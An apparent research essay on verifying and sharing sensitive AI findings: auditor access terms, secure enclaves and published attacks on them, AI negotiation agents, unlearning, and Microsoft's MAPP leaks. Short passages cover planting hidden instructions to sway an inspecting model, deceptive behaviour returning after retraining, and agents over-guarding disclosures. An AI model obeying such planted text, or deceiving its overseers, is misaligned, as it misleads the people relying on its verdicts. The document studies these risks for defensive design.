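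*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms OpenAI agreed with four outside groups in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

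| Review | What the auditors could see | Who controlled publication | Could they say that something was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | The model and confidential information | OpenAI had to approve the report | Yes, and METR's Sato listed the removals |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other material | Anthropic chose the redactions to its own report | Yes, METR discussed them in its review |
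| Four developers, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Each company, for its own evidence | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | About 1,300 agent records | OpenAI, for anything non-public | Yes, in agreed wording or through the opening statement |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | OpenAI, for sensitive information | Not independently |
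| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI may ask for confidential material to come out | Yes, and how it affects the conclusions |

The last column matters most to an outsider. An auditor can report an important gap while revealing almost nothing about the missing information. If auditors are always free to state that nothing important is missing, a report without that statement serves as a warning. If a developer forbids such statements, the public can't tell a complete report from a misleading one and has reason to distrust both. A developer with nothing important to hide should therefore want its auditors to have this freedom.

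In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the access that employees have. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said that the November terms fell short of this and made it easy for the company to hide things. Thezvi agrees that the company broke its promise but still welcomes the reviews as better than nothing.

Auditors also try to limit what their own staff can leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on a model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. For instance, they learn not to deny having access to any model, because if they denied having access to one, their silence about another would suggest that they had access to it. Such rules reduce the number of people who know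 a secret, and keeping devices on the premises stops files from leaving, but neither measure affects what the people who still know the secret remember.

Attackers target auditors' computers as well. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes it lost nothing sensitive in either case.

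### What a proof leaves defenders to work out

A proof that a capability exists doesn't show how to defend against it. Google's proof was useful because the defence, post-quantum cryptography, was already known.

Unlike an auditor, a software maintainer needs enough detail to fix the flaw. A hash, a captured flag or a zero-knowledge proof could convince the maintainer that a program has a serious flaw, but it wouldn't show which line to change. Anthropic therefore sends maintainers the full report, not just a hash.

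A demonstration also shows only the minimum a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that defences must at least withstand the abilities testers have seen, and that nobody can say how much stronger they need to be. A company that watches a model break into ten of its servers can disconnect them, but it doesn't know whether its other servers are safe.

Proofs are most useful to people who have to make a decision, such as whether to delay a release, pay for a finding or start replacing a system. They also ease Arrow's paradox, because a recipient can be confident that a finding is real before paying for it or learning the method. But a recipient that has to repair something will usually still need the method.

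## Letting a machine inspect the finding and then forget it

A program, unlike a person, can delete what it has read. The holder and the recipient could therefore let an AI model read the finding inside sealed hardware, report an agreed verdict or make a deal, and then erase everything. Unlike deposits or staged disclosure, this method aims to make disclosure reversible.

### A buyer that forgets what it does not buy

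*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) describes a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for information. Each buying agent had a question and a budget. Sellers' agents offered passages from 725 research papers, and the buyer could read a passage in full before deciding whether to buy it. The software immediately erased any passage the buyer rejected from its memory. Buyers produced better answers when they could inspect passages before buying. The models made some irrational choices, but they often avoided these when told to simulate a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who argued against overspending.

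The market's operator controlled the buying agents, so sellers could rely on the erasure. Two companies that distrust each other need some other assurance. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose that a model could act as a trusted third party if both sides agree on the model, its instructions, what each may put in and what may come out. Suppose a developer says it can get weapons advice from another lab's model. An inspection could go like this:

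1. The two companies agree on an inspection program and three permitted answers: "works", "does not work" and "unclear".
2. A neutral host loads the program into a secure enclave, and each company checks that the right program is running.
3. The developer sends its method in encrypted form, and the lab sends its model.
4. The program tries the method on the model and returns one of the three answers.
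5. The program erases both the method and the model.

The lab learns that its model is vulnerable but not how to exploit it, and the developer never sees the lab's weights.

### How a secure enclave works

Whoever runs an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe three features that make an enclave different. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing what is inside. The third feature, *remote attestation*, lets someone check from elsewhere which program the enclave is running.

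Attestation relies on a secret signing key inside the chip. The holder sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs the hash together with the number. The holder checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the hash matches the agreed program, and that the number is the one it just sent, which rules out an old report. The holder sends the finding only if all three checks pass.

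A valid attestation doesn't show that the program is safe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chip maker's enclaves, explains that they protect the environment a program runs in, not the program itself. If the agreed program has a bug that copies the finding into its answer, attestation will correctly confirm that the buggy program is running. Both sides therefore need to inspect the code, and Shumailov and colleagues say this limits them in practice to models with public weights. They also have to trust the chip's maker and whoever physically holds the machine.

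Enclaves are fast enough to run large models. Schlegel and Sun cite a benchmark in which Nvidia's version slowed the models by at most 7 percent. Purely cryptographic methods of computing on hidden data need hundreds of seconds for each token (a word or part of a word), according to Duddu and He. Making sure an enclave forgets what it has processed takes more care. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that Nvidia's enclaves had no built-in way to guarantee that they retained nothing, so operators had to use measures such as switching the power off and on.

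### NDAI agreements

Stephenson and colleagues study how an enclave would change bargaining between an inventor and an investor. The invention is worth *ω* with the investor's help, and the inventor can get a fraction *a* of that value alone. Suppose *ω* is 10 and *a* is 0.2, so the inventor can get 2 alone. Without protection, the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals. Revealing half would leave the inventor with only 1, so the inventor reveals nothing and the investor gets 0.

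Their alternative, an NDAI agreement, has five steps:

1. The inventor learns what the invention is worth.
2. Each side decides whether to let an AI agent bargain for it inside an enclave. If either refuses, they return to the unprotected game.
3. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget. The inventor gives its agent the invention, or as much of it as the enclave can safely protect.
4. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
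5. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, the enclave deletes everything.

The investor can no longer take the invention without paying, so the inventor has no reason to hold anything back. The model assumes that the agents split the gain from a deal equally. The inventor would have *aω* without a deal, so a deal adds (1 − *a*)*ω*, and the inventor receives

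*aω* + (1 − *a*)*ω*/2 = *ω*(1 + *a*)/2

In the example, the inventor gets 6 and the investor 4, so each is better off by 4.

Real agents make pricing mistakes. The inventor's agent refuses an offer that is too low, and the budget limits the investor's loss on one that is too high. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, rescaled here, inventions are worth between 0 and 10 and pricing errors are random. Without a budget cap, the investor should expect to lose money once errors can exceed 4 in either direction. A cap of 6 raises that threshold to 6. However, every underpayment ends the talks in this model, so half of all deals fail. The paper's claim that the scheme preserves most of the gains therefore seems too strong, although letting the agents make a second offer would probably save many deals.

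A zero-knowledge proof confirms only the statements that the buyer thought to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a secret product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, expects a forklift and gets an elephant. An agent that reads the whole finding could notice problems the buyer didn't ask about, such as an attack that works only on settings nobody uses.

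The main weakness for a dangerous finding is in the last step, when a successful deal gives the recipient the finding and the enclave does nothing to restrain the recipient afterwards. The partner lab in the earlier worked example would have paid, but it could still gain 6 by breaking its promise. An NDAI agreement thus secures payment and keeps findings secret when the recipient declines to buy them.

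### How valuable a secret can enclaves protect?

The company that runs an enclave might break into it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each has a probability *p* of being detected, independently of the others, and the group escapes only if nobody is detected. The chance of escape is then (1 − *p*)^*k*. If the group escapes, each member gets *ω*/*k*, and otherwise each pays a penalty *C*. Stealing the secret doesn't pay if

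(1 − *p*)^*k* × *ω*/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) × *C*

which means that the largest safe secret is worth

*k*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/(1 − *p*)^*k* × *C*

(The condition in the main text of the paper has different exponents, apparently by mistake.) For *p* = 0.1, the limits are as follows:

| Providers that must collude | Largest safe secret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11*C* |
| 3 | 1.1*C* |
| 5 | 3.5*C* |
| 10 | 18.7*C* |

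The limit rises quickly because a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed and each member gets a smaller share.

Stephenson and colleagues put the limit at about $1 billion for three colluding providers. They set *p* at only 0.005 and *C* at $7.5 billion, roughly the value of one provider's entire enclave business. They also assume that conspiracies attract extra attention. If detection is instead independent, as in the formula above, the limit falls to about $340 million.

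These figures apply only if no single enclave ever holds the whole secret. But a model has to read a finding to judge it, and if several enclaves computed jointly on hidden pieces, the long delays of cryptographic methods would return. If one enclave assembles the finding instead, that enclave's provider can steal it alone. With the same *p* and *C*, the limit is then about $38 million, which is probably too low for a leading lab's elicitation method.

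The formula is also less useful against governments. An intelligence agency has no enclave business to lose, and a method for breaking encryption could be worth far more to it than $1 billion.

### How the option to forget changes a game

Game theorists usually assume *perfect recall*, which means that players never forget what they did or what they knew. More precisely, they group the situations that a player can't tell apart into an *information set*. A player has perfect recall if, for any two situations in the same set, the player went through the same earlier information sets and made the same choices to get there.

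Schlegel and Sun add an imaginary pill that a player can take once to forget chosen information. Formally, the pill merges previously separate information sets. The player remembers taking it but can't later recover what it erased. The pill doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. The other players must see the player take it, because forgetting in secret wouldn't reassure them.

The pill removes the cause of Arrow's disclosure paradox. If a buyer who refuses to pay must take the pill, it loses the information, so it should pay whenever the information is worth more than the price.

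Schlegel and Sun illustrate this with an American agent who wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB pays through an intermediary and holds the seller in custody while it checks the list. If it doesn't want the list, its officers take the pill and get their money back. If it does, it can make the seller take the pill so that nobody else can buy the names. In the story, nothing stops an officer from writing the names down before taking the pill. The enclave's isolation has to stop the machine from sending out a copy of the finding before it forgets.

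Forgetting can also replace a promise about future conduct. In another of their examples, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day charges 0.3, then doubles the price if the customer bought. Customers foresee this, so only those with a valuation of at least 0.6 buy on the first day, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who forgets charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average. A holder might similarly tell an auditor more if the auditor's program could not keep anything for use in the next negotiation.

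### Attacks on enclaves

Since 2025, researchers have published several practical attacks on the enclaves that such schemes would use.

| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Steals Intel attestation keys and defeats AMD's memory protection |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host's start-up software | Reads protected memory on AMD machines and forges attestations |
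| BadFuse | May 2026 | Software only | Extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD chips |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the host's software, one brief visit and a $159 device | Takes over protected machines on Intel's TDX and forges attestations |

Server enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *TEE.fail*. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. By matching repeated patterns to known values, they recovered an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine. Someone with such a key can sign an attestation for any program, even one that isn't running in an enclave. The holder of a finding would then see a valid report and send the finding to a thief. The team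 also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as if it came from their own.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, using a device that silently discards new data on its way to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data. The paper compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, whose owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing. The attacker needs physical access once, to install the device, and does everything else through software. The paper lists several parties who might get that access, including data-centre staff, someone who tampers with a server in transit, and a government that compels the host to let it in.

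Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) describe such physical attacks as outside the scope of the companies' enclave protections. AMD plans no fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a similar attack, Battering RAM, to the repetitive encryption, which only new hardware can change. It adds that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack this way.

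However, guards don't stop attacks through software. Fabricked worked every time and needed no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has issued updates for it. BadFuse is harder to deal with because it extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains. A machine with old, vulnerable software could then pass as an updated one.

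Attestation also doesn't prove where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how an attacker can divert a connection, so that a user verifies a legitimate server but sends data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a secure location or accept only specific chips.

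These attacks make it unwise for either party to host the inspection. The recipient could steal the finding, and the holder could steal the recipient's model or test questions. A neutral cloud company would be a better host, but the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all develop AI or have invested heavily in companies that do. If the recipient is a government, it may be able to compel any host within its territory to cooperate. Enclaves still make theft harder and stop casual snooping, which may be enough for a finding that will soon be obsolete.

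### What a verdict reveals

Even a perfect enclave releases its answer, and the recipient can draw conclusions from it. Cerezo Sánchez (2020) makes this point in *Raziel* about secure computation in general, which hides everything about the inputs except what the output implies. A lab that receives the answer "works", for example, learns that a method for breaking its safeguards exists.

A badly designed answer can reveal much more. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, but a six-digit score has a million possible values and can convey about 20 bits. A program designed to leak the finding could encode part of it in those digits, and seven scores would be enough to leak a 128-bit key. The program could also leak information through how long it takes to run. The two sides should therefore agree on a short list of answers, a fixed running time and a maximum number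 of inspections.

Free-text reports are riskier because models often repeat or paraphrase what they have read. Duddu and He trained a model to resist requests for secrets and added a monitor that rewords answers containing sensitive information. Leaks were negligible in their tests, but the secrets in their examples were things like names and places, which are easier to recognise than the central idea of an attack. A harmless-looking sentence about the general approach could be enough for an expert to work out the attack.

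The choice of question also affects how much the labs reveal. If two labs use an enclave to learn whose model is ahead, they get the information that made races more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Asking whether both models are below an agreed danger threshold reveals less.

### Fooling the model

A holder that wants to exaggerate could word its finding to manipulate the inspecting model, perhaps by hiding an instruction to report success. If the model's weights are public, the holder can test thousands of versions on its own copy until one works. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this danger. The danger is much smaller if ordinary code runs the attack and counts the successes, because persuasive writing then has no effect on the result.

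Agents that bargain are harder to protect. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that negotiate for people against opponents who use deception and planted instructions. It concludes that reaching an agreement doesn't prove that an agent represented its principal faithfully.

The holder's agent can also fail by being too cautious. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to act for an inventor in an NDAI negotiation and measured how much the models disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 2,000 runs, they varied what the models were told about security.

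| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

On average, an unsupported claim raised disclosure nearly as much as a claim with a passing attestation, but the models differed widely. A passing attestation made seven models disclose more and three disclose less. All ten became more guarded when the attestation failed. The experiment used simulated attestations, and the models have since been superseded, so the exact figures matter less than the inconsistency.

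A holder can avoid much of this problem by taking the security decision away from its agent. Conventional software can check the attestation before the holder sends anything, and the holder can then simply instruct the agent to disclose. The holder still has to trust the agent to bargain well.

### When people have to learn the finding

Like a zero-knowledge proof, the machine's verdict can support a decision but doesn't show engineers what to repair. Once the engineers learn the finding, its holder again depends on the recipient's promises.

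A program in an enclave could sometimes make the repair itself and release only the result, such as a patch for a software flaw. This helps less than it once did, because a capable model can work out many flaws from their patches. The company would also have to install code without a full explanation of why it is needed, which a careful maintainer might refuse to do.

Erasure also complicates disputes. If the recipient thinks the verdict was wrong, it can't examine what the program inspected. The holder still has the finding and could submit a different version to a judge. To prevent this, the program can publish a hash of the finding along with its verdict.

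### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Erasing an enclave is relatively simple because the model reads the finding as temporary input, which doesn't change its weights. Knowledge a model learns in training is spread through those weights and is much harder to remove. Researchers call attempts to remove it *machine unlearning*. A recipient might offer unlearning as a remedy after training a model on a finding it should not have used, or a developer might use unlearning to make a model less dangerous before release.

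Current methods often hide knowledge without removing it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that cut the success rate of attempts to get hazardous answers from a small model by 91 percent. Yet the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. The model had learned to refuse, but it could still help someone choose between a few possible answers.

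A little further training can restore knowledge or behaviour that an unlearning method seemed to remove. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which retraining recovered more than 88 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), ordinary training on a few dozen examples restored deceptive behaviour that had been removed.

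The usual tests can miss such failures. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that a method can score well by suppressing answers without removing the underlying knowledge, and that general tests can overlook damage to harmless knowledge close to the target. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) proposes specifying what a model should keep and making it forget everything else. That might suit a model with a narrow job, but not a general assistant.

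A recipient could instead return to a copy of the model from before it used the finding. This would remove the knowledge from the model in use, but the recipient couldn't prove that it had deleted the later version. A holder should therefore treat a promise to unlearn as little better than a promise not to look, and insist that the inspecting program never trains on what it reads.

### Proving deletion with quantum physics

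A recipient can't prove that it has deleted an ordinary file, because it could have kept a copy. Physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) uses this to let a recipient prove that it has given up the chance to read an encrypted message. The paper compares this to returning a locked safe unopened, after which the recipient can't read the contents even if it later gets the key.

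The recipient proves deletion by measuring the quantum states in a way that destroys the information needed for decryption. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) defines a scheme as secure if a recipient who supplies a valid deletion certificate and then receives the key still cannot tell whether the message was a 0 or a 1. In this version, the sender communicates in ordinary bits, but the protection is unlikely to hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) makes such schemes more efficient and shows how anyone could check the certificate.

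These designs are theoretical, and they work only while the message is still encrypted. They can't make a recipient forget a finding it has already decrypted. They would naturally suit a failed escrow deal that leaves the recipient with an encrypted file, though for now leaving the file with a second keeper is simpler.

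## Repeated exchange and the threat of exclusion

Even when a finding has to be shared, its holder can still withhold the next one. AI developers test their models continually, so a lab that breaks a promise risks losing access to whatever its partners discover later. This penalty requires neither a court nor money up front, but it deters misuse only if the lab expects later findings to be worth more than what it can gain by misusing this one.

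### How much future a promise needs

Suppose several labs share findings in regular rounds. As in the earlier worked example, a lab gets 10 from each round if it keeps its promise and 16 if it breaks it, so the temptation to break it is 6. If its partners catch it cheating, they exclude it permanently and it gets 0 from every later round.

Let *q* be the detection probability and *d* the lab's *discount factor*, which is the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next round. A discount factor of 0.9 could mean that the lab is slightly impatient, or that it sees a one-in-ten chance of the exchange ending before the next round. Staying in the group is then worth

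10*d* + 10*d*² + 10*d*³ + … = 10*d*/(1 − *d*)

to the lab, not counting the current round. Breaking a promise gains it 6 now and loses it this future with probability *q*, so the lab complies if

10*dq*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 6

This simplifies to *d* ≥ 6/(6 + 10*q*). The discount factor must be at least 0.75 when the detection probability is 0.2, and at least 0.375 when detection is certain. The threshold is the same for a lab that plans to cheat in every round until its partners catch it.

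If the lab discounts the future only because the exchange might end, it expects to receive *d*/(1 − *d*) further findings.

| Temptation | Detection probability | Lowest discount factor | Further findings the lab must expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 106 | 1 | 0.91 | 10.6 |
| 106 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 53 |

The last two rows describe a single exceptional finding, such as an elicitation method that would put the recipient ahead of all its rivals. Misusing it is worth 100 more than misusing an ordinary finding, while later findings are as valuable as before. At four findings a year, 53 findings would take more than 13 years to arrive, and few AI developers plan that far ahead. The threat of exclusion is therefore weakest for the most valuable secrets. A deposit could make up for this, but for a lab with a discount factor of 0.75 and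 a detection probability of 0.2, it would have to be 500.

Exclusion also does little to deter a lab that is well ahead of its partners, because it learns less from them. If each round is worth only 2 to such a lab and the temptation is still 6, the lab must expect 15 further findings for exclusion to deter it at a detection probability of 0.2. A lab that expects to pull far ahead soon is in a similar position, which is close to Romer's argument about OpenAI and FrontierMath.

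The other labs also lose when they expel a partner. In a group of six, if each lab gets an equal share of its 10 from each of the other five, every remaining lab loses 2 a round after an expulsion. They may prefer to take the offender back, and an offender that expects this has less to fear. A temporary exclusion is easier to carry out and can be enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a detection probability of 0.2, four rounds of exclusion would deter a temptation of 6.

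### When partners make mistakes

Partners will miss some breaches of the agreement and may also accuse an honest lab. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies whether cooperation can survive such errors. In its model, companies agree to tell each other about attacks on their computers and weaknesses in their defences. Each then either discloses everything or hides something.

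In the simplest example, a company gains *G* from every other company that discloses and loses *L* from the extra work and reputational damage of disclosing itself. Take six companies with *G* = 1 and *L* = 3. If all of them disclose, each gets 2, and if none do, each gets 0. But a company that hides while the other five disclose gets 5, so in a single round nobody discloses.

The companies then play repeatedly, and an outside monitor publicly rates each one after every round. The monitor faults an honest company less than half the time and a dishonest one more than half the time. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that companies that care enough about the future can sustain nearly full disclosure despite the monitor's errors. In their two-company example, a bad rating for one company shifts future benefits from it to the other, so the two are never penalized at the same time. These shifts can be smaller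 when the ratings are more accurate.

The paper's second result replaces the monitor with the companies' opinions of each other, which they announce after every round. It requires at least three companies. In the model, a company's report doesn't affect its own payoff, so the company has no reason to lie. Competing AI labs would have a reason to lie if they stood to win customers from an expelled rival.

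The proofs establish that some level of patience is enough, but not what that level is, and they assume that monitoring costs nothing. The model also covers companies that withhold information, but not companies that leak it. A company that withholds a finding can make up for it by disclosing in the next round, whereas later good behaviour can't reverse a leak. The results are therefore more encouraging about getting labs to contribute findings than about getting them to protect the findings they receive.

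Mistakes strengthen the case for temporary rather than permanent exclusion. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the detection probability is 0.2, and partners wrongly fault an honest lab in 5 percent of rounds. Without mistakes, membership would be worth 100 to an honest lab. With permanent exclusion it is worth about 69, because the lab will probably lose its place eventually. Excluding offenders for eight rounds is just long enough to deter cheating, and it raises the value of membership to about 80.

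### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft has relied on the threat of exclusion since 2008, when it set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the programme, explains that attackers were studying Microsoft's monthly updates to work out which flaws the updates fixed, so makers of antivirus and similar software had to do the same just as fast. Microsoft therefore began giving these companies details of the flaws shortly before each update, free of charge.

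Members receive a technical description of each flaw and instructions for spotting attacks that use it. Some also receive *proof-of-concept code*, which triggers the flaw without doing damage. Members sign an NDA and can't release their own protections before Microsoft's update. Microsoft keeps the advance notice short to limit the harm from a leak.

Microsoft says its current terms exclude companies that make or sell attack tools. Applicants must reveal any obligation to report flaws to third parties. Ten and 30 days after each update, members report on the data and on the protections they built with it. Members that fall short risk suspension or expulsion, and Microsoft makes membership decisions "in its sole discretion". Microsoft therefore both holds the findings and judges breaches, though it has less reason to make a false accusation than a holder that would keep a forfeited deposit.

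Microsoft carried out the threat in 2012. That March it fixed a critical flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, proof-of-concept code for the flaw was online within hours. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his work in the code. He had submitted it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to software makers, and the Initiative denied leaking it. The code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the details appeared to match what MAPP members had received.

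In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that one member, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its NDA and that Microsoft had removed it. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* notes that Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPTech. SecurityWeek could not establish why DPTech had leaked the code.

Exclusion worked as a penalty here and took about two months, but it is harder to tell whether it deterred anyone else. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft investigated two other Chinese members over suspected leaks in 2021, after a Chinese group known as Hafnium and other state-linked hackers carried out one of the worst breaches in the company's history.

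### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

A larger case followed in 2025, involving the SharePoint flaw from the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates the flaw at the contest |
| 24 June | First notice to MAPP members |
| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice, and the first known attacks |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases an update that only partly fixes the problem |
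| 20 July | Microsoft begins releasing emergency fixes |

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative gave the dates of the notices, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reports that the attacks affected more than 400 servers. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) lists US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies among the victims. The victims also included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Microsoft attributed attacks to two groups linked to the Chinese state and to a third group based in China. Its *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) connects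 the third group to ransomware.

Childs concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere". Experts who spoke to The Wire China agreed, because several groups had attacked at once, a day before the update. At least 19 of the programme's roughly 100 members were Chinese, and 12 of them also reported software flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service.

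This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't identify a leaker. The first attacks coincided with the third notice, but that means less than it seems to because some members had already had details for 13 days. Microsoft also releases its updates on a predictable schedule, so anyone who knew about the flaw had reason to use it before 8 July. The attackers might have discovered it independently or stolen it from someone outside the programme.

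Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on 25 July that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from MAPP. By late August the company had released no details of the investigation, according to SC Media UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access*, and had not publicly accused any member.

Microsoft changed the terms that month anyway. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer get proof-of-concept code, only a general written description. Under the current terms, these members get information six hours before an update. Others can get it 24 hours before, or five days before if they have a good record.

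The change needed no proof against any member, which makes it more practical than expulsion when a holder has many suspects and little evidence. It also gives members with no reporting duty more to lose, since a breach could end their longer notice. However, it treats careful Chinese companies like careless ones and gives their customers later and weaker protection.

### When the law conflicts with the promise

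Microsoft singled out countries with reporting laws because a member in one of them may be legally required to pass on what it has promised to keep secret. China's rules on software flaws took effect in September 2021. According to the translation in the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), a company that supplies a network product must report any flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules encourage everyone else to report flaws too. They also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's supplier.

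Experts disagree about whether the two-day reporting duty covers flaws in other companies' products. Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a Chinese law firm's commentary, apply it only to a supplier's own products. Under this reading, a Chinese security company that learned of a SharePoint flaw from Microsoft would have no duty to report it. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, think the duty extends to products a company merely uses. They point out that regulators suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership after it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba did not make. The wording of the rules supports the narrower reading, but a company also has to consider how officials will behave, and after the Alibaba case it would be prudent to report.

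A report can reach agencies beyond the ministry that receives it. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry must share its information with China's national computer emergency centre, whose database is open to partners including the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a contractor for the Chinese military. Companies also have reasons to report voluntarily. The American advocacy think tank FDD (2025) mentions financial benefits. Ten of the 19 Chinese MAPP members had a top-level status with the state security database that requires reporting at least 20 flaws a year, three of them critical.

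Legal pressure of this kind makes exclusion less effective. Suppose a member loses 5 in fines and official favour in every round that it keeps its promise. Keeping the promise is then worth 5 instead of 10, and the temptation to break it rises from 6 to 11. At a detection probability of 0.2, the member must expect 11 further findings, instead of 3, to keep its promise. Official favour probably matters more than the fines, since Duan and Xie give a maximum of only 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a supplier that fails to report.

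Short notice reduces the conflict. If a member learns of a flaw two weeks before the update and must report it within two days, the ministry has at least 12 days to use it. With six hours' notice, the member can wait until almost two days after the update and still meet the deadline, though it could report immediately.

Cary and Del Rosso say the rules apply to companies doing business in China, so Microsoft may also have a duty to report. If so, the Chinese government could learn of a flaw without any MAPP member breaking a promise.

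Excluding Chinese companies altogether would also hurt Microsoft. It removed the security company Qihoo 360 from MAPP in 2020, after the United States imposed export controls on the firm. Qihoo 360 had reported many flaws in Microsoft's products, but *Dragon Tails* found that it almost disappeared from Microsoft's acknowledgements that July. According to the report, the export controls are the most convincing explanation, although Microsoft may have published some of the company's earlier reports without naming it. Adam Kozy, a consultant quoted by The Wire China, wants China to face consequences for leaks but favours keeping Chinese members, because they help the United States see what China can do.

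### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The closest arrangement among AI developers is the voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. As of May 2026, the Forum listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. The list did not include xAI or any Chinese developers.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

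- **Vulnerabilities:** ways to defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data, such as jailbreaks.
- **Threats:** attempts to steal or tamper with models, and who may be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

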